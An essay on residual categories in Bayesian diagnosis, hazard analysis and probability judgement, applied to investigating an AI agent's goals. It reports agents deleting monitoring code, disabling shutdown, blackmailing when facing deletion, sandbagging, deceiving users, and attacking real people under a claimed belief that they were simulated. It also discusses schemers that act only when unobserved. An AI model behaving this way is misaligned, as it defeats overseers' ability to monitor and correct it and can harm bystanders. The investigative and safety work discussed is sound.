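# Residual categories in medical diagnosis and hazard analysis, and their use in inferring an AI system's goals

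## What diagnosis, hazard analysis and claims about AI goals have in common

A residual category is the entry at the end of a list of possible causes that covers whatever the list leaves out. Doctors write "other causes" at the end of a differential diagnosis, the list of diagnoses they are considering. Safety engineers, who work out in advance how a reactor or a spacecraft could fail, allow for failures that nobody has identified. People who investigate AI systems now face the same problem. When an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, does something alarming, several goals could explain it, or none.

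The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* opens with a case of this kind, in which a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. The model may have been confused and thought the deletion would make the program run faster. In that case, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them would be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection. The right remedy depends on the cause, just as a doctor treats chest pain differently depending on whether it comes from heartburn or a heart attack. The post calls the investigation of causes "model forensics".

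### What counts as a goal, and as evidence of one

"Goal" here means an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about across varied situations, and that predicts what the system will do in new ones. A system can have a goal in this sense without having feelings or an inner life. The post similarly defines motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. A single deletion is therefore not enough to establish a goal, because someone has to show that the same outcome recurs when the circumstances change.

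Most of the evidence comes from how models behave in tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes simulated deployments in which an agent's failure would plausibly do harm, runs models through them with an open-source auditing tool called Petri, and reviews the transcripts by hand. Investigators also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. They change the prompt or the environment and rerun the case to see whether the behaviour persists, and they take measurements inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reviews several studies that use such measurements. In one, a GPT model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board that causally affected its output.

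All of this evidence has gaps. A representation of the board shows what a system takes its situation to be, but not what its goal is. Behaviour has a more basic limit. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), even if an agent is assumed to be competent and to act optimally, an observer can only partly predict from its past behaviour what it will do in a new environment, because the observer does not know the agent's model of the world and different models can make different actions optimal.

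Someone inferring an AI system's goals also has less prior knowledge to work with than a doctor or an engineer. Doctors have records of how common each disease is, and engineers often have failure counts for pumps and valves. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that for animals, feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable first guesses in most situations. Researchers still dispute which drives, if any, to attribute to language models, and they are often unsure what a model believes as well. An observer who knew either the belief or the goal could often infer the other from the action, but when both are unknown, many combinations of belief and goal fit the same action.

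### Bayes' rule with a residual

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for weighing such explanations. Each hypothesis has a prior (its probability before the evidence) and a likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true). Multiplying the two and dividing by the sum of the products for all the hypotheses gives the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. For candidate explanations H₁ to Hₙ, a residual hypothesis R ("the true cause is none of these") and evidence E:

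P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) ÷ [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(E | Hₙ) + P(R) × P(E | R)]

The posteriors sum to one only if the list is exhaustive, and R is there to make it so. Here is the deleted monitoring code with invented figures:

| Hypothesis | Prior × likelihood | Posterior with the residual | Posterior without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent was trying to speed up the program | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 | 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 50% | 0.12 ÷ 0.18 = 67% |
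| The agent was trying to escape monitoring | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 | 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 25% | 0.06 ÷ 0.18 = 33% |
| Residual | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 | 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 25% | left out |

Leaving out the residual raises the probability of each named candidate by a third, but the ratio between them stays at two to one because their shared denominator cancels. An investigator who forgets the residual will therefore still rank the candidates correctly but will be too confident in each one.

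The error can be much larger than a third. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, imagine a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests come back positive. The probability of that result is one in ten billion for the careful kitchen and about three in ten thousand for the careless one. If she began by thinking the two equally probable, she should now think the careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as the careful one, which gives it a posterior of 99.99997%. She then realizes that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case five positives were certain. If she had given contamination a prior of 1% at the outset, its posterior would now be about 98%. The posterior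 for the careless kitchen would be under 2%, although it would still be more than three million times as probable as the careful one.

When someone names a new cause, they take its prior from the residual's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, the discovery of a new disease reduces the prior of "some unknown disease" by the prior of the new disease and leaves the priors of the other diagnoses unchanged. In the table, an investigator who thought of a third explanation (the agent took the whole session for a puzzle, say) and gave it a prior of 0.05 would cut the residual from 0.20 to 0.15 and leave the first two priors alone.

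### The missing likelihood

The residual's likelihood of 0.30 in the table has no justification, because "something else", unlike "escape monitoring", implies nothing in particular about what an agent will do. For the same incident, a residual likelihood of 0.10 makes the three posteriors 60%, 30% and 10%, while 0.90 makes them 33%, 17% and 50%.

Statisticians were arguing about residual categories by 1962, in a printed discussion transcribed in *G.A. Barnard* (2014) on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics. Leonard Savage held that one can always complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else". George Barnard objected that nobody knows the probability of a penny coming up heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley thought this was a distraction, because every posterior probability is conditional on the hypotheses suggested so far, and new ones can be added when someone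 thinks of them. Barnard replied that two such probabilities are comparable only if they rest on the same assumptions. A probability of one third reached with one set of alternatives in mind need not mean the same as one third reached with another. E. S. Pearson suggested that people start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional and "when you come to the answer you forget about it". Pearson's remark is the most useful of these to anyone reading an investigator's report, since the headline finding tends to leave out the condition.

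Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, traces the name "the catchall" to a 1970 essay by the philosopher Abner Shimony. In a longer paper from about the same time, Salmon explains why he calls its likelihood "intractable". The catch-all is equivalent to the claim that at least one hypothesis that either nobody has taken seriously or nobody has conceived is true. Some of these hypotheses would make the evidence certain and others would make it impossible. The likelihood of the catch-all is an average over all of them, which can't be calculated because no one can list them. Salmon thought that trying to calculate it would mean guessing the future history of science.

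Salmon's solution is to compare two named theories so that the catch-all cancels, as it did in the table. That works for a scientist who must pick a theory to work with, but Salmon acknowledges that it yields only comparisons. He also gives a good example of this limitation. In the 1830s the physicist David Brewster found dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases, and neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could account for them. A ratio between the two theories would still have favored one of them. With hindsight, Salmon observes, the catch-all was looking very strong, because the explanation had to wait for twentieth-century physics. A ratio between two candidate goals can't tell a company whether its agent has the goal of escaping oversight, because that question compares one candidate with everything else.

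The prior of the residual, or catch-all, hypothesis is also disputed. Savage considered it "definitely very small", and said the method would work provided one could believe this in good faith. According to Salmon, Shimony thought that science is hard enough to justify low priors for the hypotheses people have proposed and a fairly high one for the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn add that Shimony advised against putting a number on the catch-all's prior. They follow him, treat its prior and likelihood as unknown quantities throughout the calculation, and accept that the posteriors of the named hypotheses then have no definite value. Savage's condition looks hard to meet for AI goals, because the eventual explanation of an odd behaviour has often been one that few people would have listed beforehand. Medicine partly remedies the missing likelihood with the leak probability, the chance that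 a finding appears when none of the listed causes is present. Estimating it from data or expert judgement requires some experience of unexplained cases.

### What the residual may hide

"None of the above" can be true for different reasons, the simplest being that nobody thought of the actual cause. *Why did my model do that?* reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 deceived its user. The investigators traced the deception to the model's goal of staying consistent with previous behaviour that they had constructed for it. No other model they studied did the same. It is hard to see how anyone could have listed this cause in advance, just as a doctor cannot list a disease before it is discovered.

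In other cases, people know of a cause but leave it off the list because it seems too unlikely, such as a rare disease in a patient who does not fit the usual picture, or a valve that engineers assumed nobody would leave shut. In one test that the warning-shot post describes, R1 underperformed on mathematics problems after reading documentation about what would happen if it scored too well. The alarming interpretation was deliberate sandbagging, but the investigators found that the model often took the documentation for an instruction to do badly. Misread instructions are a familiar cause of error that had been given too little weight. A better sense of how often models misread things might have helped here, but thinking up more possible causes would not have.

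There may also be no single cause. The post, drawing on the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey, warns that a model may be "split-brained". It may hold a belief at one point in the text and lack it at another, or one circuit may drive a behaviour while a different circuit represents disapproval of it. If the deletion came about that way, "what was the agent's goal?" has no correct answer, and adding more goals to the list will not produce one. Savage made a similar point about californium. Asking for its melting point assumes that it has one, he said, but the metal might turn to vapour without melting.

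### One cause or several

The table treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, as a differential diagnosis often does. The patient has pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung or something else, the probabilities sum to one, and evidence for one diagnosis counts against the others. Doctors know this is a simplification, since a patient can have both pneumonia and a clot.

Hazard analysis makes the opposite assumption, that several causes can be present at once, so their probabilities need not sum to 100%. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a system failure into its possible causes. An "or" gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an "and" gate means that the failure needs all of them. Suppose two independent faults, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, meet at an "or" gate. The chance of failure is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28, slightly below 0.3 because both faults sometimes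 occur at once. If the system has failed, the probability that the first fault is present is 0.1 ÷ 0.28 = 36%, and the probability that the second is present is 71%, for a total of 107%. At an "and" gate, the same two faults would cause a failure only 2% of the time.

In a differential diagnosis, the residual takes probability from the named diagnoses, so a doctor who omits it overestimates how well the diagnosis is established. In a fault tree, it is an extra branch that adds to the total risk without changing the probabilities of the known faults, so an engineer who omits it underestimates how often the machine will fail.

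An investigation of an AI agent may need categories that exclude each other or a scheme that allows several causes at once, depending on the question. The warning-shot post separates misalignment, in which the system knew it was going against its user's intent and went ahead, from a mistake, in which it caused harm without realising. A given act can't be both, at least if the model is coherent enough for "knew" to have a definite meaning. But several factors can contribute to the same act. The post describes work by Hopman and colleagues, who tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 would blackmail people when it faced deletion. Removing one instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, cut the rate of blackmail from 86% to 18%. The instruction evidently accounted for much of the blackmail, but something else has to explain the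 18% that remained. The post also warns that a factor can seem irrelevant when investigators remove it alone but turn out to matter when they remove it together with another. This would happen with two causes joined by an "or" gate, each sufficient by itself.

If an exclusive list has the entries "the prompt" and "a drive for self-preservation", each meaning that cause alone, a case caused by both belongs in the residual category. The investigator will then report an unknown cause even though both causes were on the list.

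### Closing on an innocent explanation, or on a sinister one

If an investigator mistakes an agent's evasion of oversight for confusion, the company installs a filter that the agent will get around. If the investigator mistakes confusion for evasion, the company spends heavily on the wrong remedy, and people are less inclined to believe the next alarm. Both mistakes fit what doctors call premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis before checking the reasonable alternatives.

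In most of the published cases, a sinister reading did not hold up. The warning-shot post lists ten. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, and the behaviour disappeared once the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction had priority. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on telling confusion from malign intent, also starts from the premise that a concerning action can have a benign cause.

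The ten cases were collected to make a point, though, so we can't use them to estimate how often alarming behaviour is innocent. "Benign" also covers a wide range of explanations. Anthropic attributed the overly aggressive actions of its Claude Mythos Preview model to an overzealous drive to complete the user's task, which outweighed the riskiness of the actions. That explanation clears the model of plotting, but the drive looks very like a goal in the sense defined above, and an unwelcome one.

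There are reasons to expect the opposite mistake to become more common. The post notes that a reasonable observer starts out sceptical of misalignment, and that a competent misaligned model would probably act where it had plausible deniability, so an innocent explanation would usually be available. Shimony's *Vindication*, a reply to a critic, restates what he called the tempering condition, that a seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough that it could be accepted by the end of the inquiry. An investigator who gives either "escape monitoring" or "misread the instructions" a prior of one in a billion has decided the matter before looking at the evidence.

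Ruling out a listed cause does not show that the actual cause was harmless, because the residual category also includes harmful ones. An agent that was not trying to escape monitoring may have deleted the code for some other reason that its developers would consider worse.

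## Drawing up the list of candidate explanations

A carelessly compiled list of explanations leaves a large residual. Doctors and engineers have procedures for compiling the list, and researchers have tested some of these procedures by having separate teams analyse the same system.

### How doctors and engineers build a list

A doctor starts from the presenting complaint, the symptom that brought the patient in. Each complaint has a standard list of possible causes, which for chest pain includes heartburn, a strained muscle and a heart attack. The doctor then adds the "must not miss" conditions, such as a tear in the aorta. These go on the list even if they are improbable, because they can kill a patient within hours if missed. Many doctors also run through a checklist of types of disease (infection, cancer, injury, drug side effects and so on) and ask whether each could produce the symptom.

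Getting the list right depends on describing the complaint correctly. A patient who feels "dizzy" may mean that the room spins or that they nearly fainted, and those complaints have different possible causes. Likewise, "the agent deleted the monitoring code" describes what happened in an AI incident, but "the agent evaded oversight" also assumes an explanation.

Engineers often start from the parts of a system. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team maps a machine or process step by step, asks how each part could fail, and works out what would follow. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that the scores are only rankings, so multiplying them is meaningless. Scores of 3, 8 and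 8 give 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8, but raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first product and 24 to the second. A team that ignores everything below a cut-off may drop a real cause because of the arithmetic.

Unlike FMEA, a fault tree starts with a system failure and works back to its causes. The engineer writes the failure at the top, asks what could directly produce it, joins the answers with "and" and "or" gates, and repeats the question for each answer until the causes are simple enough to have known failure rates. This catches combinations of faults, which FMEA tends to miss because it considers failures one at a time. But a tree covers only the failure at the top, and a missing branch is hard to notice, as the experiments on pruned fault trees in the next section show.

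A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, uses guide words. The team states what each part of the design should do, for example that coolant should flow from the tank to the reactor at a certain rate. It then applies words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" to that statement and asks what could cause each deviation. "Other than" leads the team to ask what would happen if something other than coolant flowed through the pipe. This helps reduce the residual category because the team asks about a particular pipe instead of asking "what else could go wrong?"

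An investigator could apply the same words to an instruction. If a user told an agent to delete old log files, "more" suggests that the agent deleted files that only looked like logs, and "other than" suggests that it was following another instruction it had read along the way.

### What separate teams find

Some of the clearest evidence on how complete these lists are comes from hospitals, which borrowed the methods from industry. For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran two workshops on the same day about a London service that monitors patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. One used a health-care version of FMEA. The other used SWIFT, a quicker method in which facilitators ask questions such as "what if the patient list was not obtained?" at each step. Each workshop had five people (three pharmacists, an administrator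 and a software developer), and both had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks.

The FMEA workshop found 72 risks and the SWIFT workshop found 61. Only 17 of the SWIFT risks had a full match on the FMEA list, and another 11 had a partial match. The FMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all.

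Earlier work on the same service had also found problems that both workshops missed. Investigations of past incidents had identified communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a central weakness. Participants in both workshops said little about it because the task diagram covered only the service itself. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" the subject because it didn't fit the structure of the method. Nobody in either workshop mentioned needle safety, although the clinic takes blood samples.

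Shebl and colleagues compared FMEA lists with a hospital group's incident reports. Two teams had analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Of the 22 relevant incidents that staff reported over three years, 13 (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses. Neither team had thought of these, though they were the most common failure in the database. The sample is small and staff don't report everything, so the true coverage could be well above or below 59%.

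Most of the people in these workshops were new to the methods and had only hours to apply them. Professional engineers with months to spend on a reactor presumably do better. But a team looking into an AI incident will often be more like the clinic, with a few people, little time and a method that is new to them. Researchers in this area usually advise using several methods, but 49 of the 62 studies in a *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used only one.

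### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists can also show roughly how many items are missing from both. Biologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then estimate the total from the share of a second catch that is marked.

Suppose one team lists 12 possible causes of an incident, a second team lists 10, and 6 causes are on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10 causes, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the causes there are, then its 12 causes are 60% of the total:

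Estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Causes found by at least one team = 12 + 10 − 6 = 16

Estimated number missing from both lists = 20 − 16 = 4

Potts and colleagues estimated the total number of risks in the warfarin service with Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples. They counted each partial match as half a match and got 190. The workshops had found about 110 different risks, so by this estimate about 80 were on neither list. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the same risk. Treating partial matches as full ones would give about 150, and ignoring them would give about 260.

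The method assumes that the teams are independent, meaning that a cause on the first team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second team's. This is rarely true, because some causes are obvious to everybody. Suppose a system has 40 causes, of which 5 are so obvious that both teams always find them, while each team has a one-in-five chance of finding each of the other 35. On average, each team lists 12 causes and the lists share 6.4. The formula then gives a total of 22.5 causes, which would mean that about 5 are missing from both lists, when in fact about 22 are.

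The estimate is too low when teams tend to find the same things, and this is the usual error. Shared training, facilitators and diagrams all make it more likely. Two language models asked to list explanations would probably also overlap heavily, since they learned from much of the same text. The estimate is too high if the teams deliberately search different areas, or if whoever compares the lists fails to recognise that two descriptions refer to the same cause.

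Neither team can find causes outside their shared scope, so the figure of 190 leaves out problems that arise between services. For an AI incident, it makes sense to treat such a figure as a rough minimum. Two people should write their lists separately before they talk, and a third should decide which entries match. If the lists barely overlap, it is too early to start ruling out explanations.

The number of causes missing from a list also doesn't determine the probability that the true cause is missing. The four unlisted causes in the example might all be unlikely, or one of them might be the most common cause, as missed doses were. Estimating the residual's probability requires a record of how often past lists omitted the true cause.

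### A starting list for an AI agent

The deleted monitoring code from the previous section can serve as the complaint. Here are six candidate explanations for it, with invented details:

| Candidate explanation | How it would account for the deletion |
|---|---|
| Misread or conflicting instructions | The user asked the agent to remove unused files, and the agent took the monitoring code for one |
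| Learned shortcut to reward | Training rewarded fast programs, and the program runs faster without the monitor |
| Imitation of a role | The files read like a story about a rebellious AI, and the agent continued the story |
| Reaction to being tested | The agent took the session for an exercise with nothing real at stake |
| Concealed aim | The agent wanted to do something that the monitor would have caught |
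| No stable aim | Chance variation led to the deletion, and most reruns of the same session go differently |

Misread instructions are on the list because they explained the behavior in several published investigations, including the one into the mathematics models that disabled their shutdown mechanism.

Learned shortcuts arise because training strengthens whatever earns a good score, which may not be what the developers wanted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a medical system that learned to predict disease from the watermarks that hospitals put on chest X-rays. Such a shortcut can count as a goal in the sense used here if it carries over to new situations.

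Role imitation is a candidate explanation because, at an earlier stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing, including fiction about machines that turn against their makers. A scenario that resembles such a story may therefore lead the model to behave like a character in it.

Evaluations of models suggest one candidate explanation, that the model was reacting to being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, and stated that they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reran the task in a simulation with added evidence that the target was real. The model still attacked, often in conditions where it said, when asked directly, that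 the attack would harm a real person. The investigators suspect motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue its task. The list therefore needs two entries for "it thought it was a test": one where the belief led to the act, so that correcting it would have stopped the model, and one where the stated belief only justified what the model was going to do anyway.

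A concealed aim is the "must not miss" entry. It comes largely from the theoretical worry that a capable system could pursue a goal its developers never intended and hide this from them. It belongs on the list even when it looks improbable because, like a torn aorta, it could do serious harm if missed.

These six entries mostly describe what was happening in the model. Going through the system's components one at a time, as in FMEA, brings up others. The components CSET lists are the training data, the training goal, the model's architecture, the software around the model, and the context it is given. When DeepSeek released its R1 model, many users noticed that it refused to criticise China's ruling party. The refusals disappeared when people ran the model without DeepSeek's software around it. Anyone who had listed only the model's possible goals would have missed the software as an explanation.

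Ordinary faults in the environment belong on the list too. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes 2,000 runs in which researchers gave agents harmless simulated errors, such as a missing web page. In 1,297 of the runs, the agent went on to do something of medium or high severity, such as sending unsolicited emails or changing settings without being asked. An investigator who reads only the harmful step may miss the error message that came before it. The model's own written reasoning is another source of candidates, and a later section covers both that reasoning and ways to test the candidates.

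### When there may be no stable aim

"No stable aim" is an odd entry because it denies that the behaviour has the kind of explanation the investigator is looking for. The most developed attempt to measure it is *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), by researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme and their colleagues. The paper examines whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time.

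They split a model's error into two parts. Bias is the part that persists when the model attempts the same task many times, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose a model answers a question with four options 30 times and always picks the same wrong answer. All of the error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. Now suppose it picks the right answer 15 times and each wrong answer 5 times. If each answer is scored by its squared distance from the correct one, a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2, so the average error is 1. Bias² accounts for 0.33 of this and variance for 0.67, so the incoherence is 67%. The main analysis uses a logarithmic version of the same split, and the researchers got similar patterns from the other versions they tried.

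The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025, with at least 30 attempts at each question in most experiments. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software bugs to fix, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

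The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was random. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the longer attempts were more incoherent. When they asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every attempt.

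The results for model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In the experiment with the small models, larger models learned the target faster than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

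In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a user called RobertM criticizes both the paper's definition of incoherence and its conclusion. The post points out that incoherence measures only the make-up of a model's errors, so a model that is almost never wrong can be highly "incoherent" if its few errors are random. This says little about whether the model can pursue a goal. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones.

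In the comments on the post, one of the researchers conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what they measured, and they revised their blog post. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, defended the paper, arguing that a model whose errors are mostly random is safer because any wrong goal it pursues will differ from one copy to the next. He also pointed to a positive link between intelligence and incoherence in two of the paper's three settings. One of those is a survey in which eleven people ranked animals, companies, AI models and famous humans by intelligence or by coherence, which is weak evidence for a claim about how AI systems fail. The revised summary calls the relationship inconsistent, which seems right.

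The result about length is more robust, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that it may come from the questions. Perhaps a short chain of reasoning can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can make any of them look plausible. The correlation would then be real, but we would learn little about the models from it. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) supports a cause in the models. Across 11 model families, agents able to do a task sometimes failed because random choices gradually took them away from the sequence of steps that usually works.

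*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* raises an objection that matters more to an investigator. It argues that a single measure of incoherence mixes up an agent that lost track of an early warning, an agent that never looked for the danger, and an agent that had all the information and still chose badly. Each needs a different remedy. "No stable aim" is therefore best treated as a heading with more specific candidates under it, since an investigator who stops at the heading has found only that the behaviour varies.

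RobertM also complains that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, meaning models that hide a goal and work towards it. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. This is true of a schemer that acts at every opportunity. But a schemer that acted only when it thought it was unobserved would delete the monitor in some runs and not in others, depending on small cues. Its errors would look random to someone who didn't know which cues mattered.

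Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task with a correct answer, and therefore provides little evidence about open-ended or hidden goals. An investigator can't use the study to estimate how probable it is that a particular alarming act was random, but can adopt its practice of rerunning the same situation many times before asking what the agent was after. If the act recurs in most runs, as Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail did in 86% of them, "no stable aim" is a poor explanation. If it occurs in one run out of 30, chance is a serious candidate, but so is a goal that depends on something the investigator hasn't yet varied.

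## Why unlisted causes are judged too unlikely

Even after a careful search for explanations, people must decide how much probability to leave for causes they missed. Psychologists have studied this by omitting some causes from a list and asking people how likely "everything else" is. People who see the shortened list usually assign much less probability to the omitted causes than people who see the full list.

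### The car that fails to start

In the best-known experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, *Fault Trees*) showed students a fault tree for a car that won't start. It had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". For 100 trips delayed by a starting failure, the students estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused. One group saw the full tree, a second saw it without the starting system, ignition and mischief, and a third saw it without the battery, fuel system and other engine problems.

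Every version of the tree included "all other problems," so anyone who noticed that the ignition was missing could count it there. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account by the same three researchers, gives figures for one of the pruned trees. Students who saw the full tree blamed the starting system, ignition and mischief for 39 of every 100 delays and "all other problems" for about 8. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have given "all other problems" about 47. They gave it only about twice as many as the first group did, and blamed the battery, fuel system and engine for most of the shortfall.

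The students' instructions said that the categories on the chart "probably don't cover all possibilities", but this warning had little effect. A similar sentence at the end of an investigator's report will probably have little effect on its readers too.

A second study produced the same result, and people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely. A short list can therefore make the named causes look more important and the failure itself look rarer. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that presenting a branch as two separate branches increased the importance people gave it.

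Comparing the two groups can't show which was closer to the truth. The students with the pruned tree may have forgotten about ignition faults, or the students with the full tree may have judged them too likely because the diagram listed them. The gap shows only that the answers depended heavily on the diagram, since the cars were the same.

### Whether experience helps

Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. The mechanics were almost as insensitive as the students to branches missing from the diagram of car trouble, such as the ignition.

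Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but still assigned too little probability to the missing categories. Knowledge may therefore reduce the bias without eliminating it. Investigators of AI systems will probably do worse than mechanics, since few of them have seen hundreds of similar incidents whose causes were later established.

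The remedy depends on why people underrate unlisted causes. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. The first is availability, meaning the missing causes don't come to mind. The second is ambiguity, meaning people stretch the listed categories to cover the missing causes, for instance by counting an ignition fault as an engine problem. The third is credibility, meaning people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. To separate the three explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately observed which causes people could generate.

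An investigator can guard against all three with little effort. The separate lists that colleagues write for a capture-recapture estimate also help with availability. Defining each category in a sentence helps with ambiguity, for example by specifying whether "misread instructions" includes an instruction that the agent found in a file. Credibility may be the hardest to deal with, because a list in a formal report looks complete even if two people wrote it in an afternoon. It would help to state in the report how the list was made.

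### Doctors and "none of the above"

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, ran a similar experiment on 59 house officers (doctors in hospital training) at Stanford University. The doctors read about a 22-year-old actress who had had pain in her lower right abdomen for 12 hours and whose last period was four weeks earlier. Half of them estimated the probability of gastroenteritis (a stomach infection), ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told all the doctors that the patient had only one condition, so each doctor's estimates had to add up to 100%.

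| Entry | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy (by subtraction) | about 19% | about 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

The longer list contained no new information about the patient. Pain in the lower right abdomen is a textbook sign of appendicitis, so the doctors with the short list knew of the disease. Either they allowed too little probability for it in "none of the above", or the doctors with the long list judged it too likely.

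The choice of list also changed the ratio between the two named diagnoses, which under Bayes' rule should not depend on the list. Gastroenteritis went from about 1.6 times as probable as ectopic pregnancy to about equally probable. These are rough averages from about 30 doctors per list, but they show a risk in avoiding the residual by comparing only two candidates, as Salmon suggested. The comparison is safe if the probabilities are calculated, but a poor list may also distort it if they come from intuition.

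Experienced doctors did no better when each of them judged a single possibility. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old retired farmer with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician estimated the probability of one outcome, knowing that others were judging different ones:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
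| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these must happen, so the total should be 100%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. This is better evidence of error than the actress's case, because the researchers could compare the answers with data from outside the experiment.

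To check whether people simply overrate any outcome they are asked about, the researchers gave the farmer's case to 149 medical students in Toronto. They asked half for the probability that he would survive his stay and the other half for the probability that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. So the error comes from comparing something specific with a vague remainder that covers several possibilities, not from being asked about an outcome.

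The students' 99% could easily mislead an investigator. If one colleague says there is a 30% chance that an agent was hiding an aim, and another says there is a 70% chance that it was not, their figures agree. But both may still have neglected most of the other things the agent could have been doing.

The effect also appeared when people were asked to make a decision and not to estimate a probability. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with lupus, a disease of the immune system, who had a fever and a headache. Her symptoms pointed mostly to sinusitis. For half of the students, the description ended by saying that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". For the other half, that sentence also named four serious conditions, such as bleeding around the brain. Of the students who saw only sinusitis, 20% would have ordered a brain scan, compared with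 32% of those who saw the longer list. The equivalent in an AI investigation would be a team deciding whether to run more tests after reading a summary that mentions only "a misread instruction".

### Support theory

The usual explanation of these results is support theory. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

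P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

If B is a specific explanation, the formula looks harmless. If B is "anything but A", people do not add up the support for everything it covers. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write the support for the remainder as a fraction, w, of what it should be. With four possible explanations A, B, C and D:

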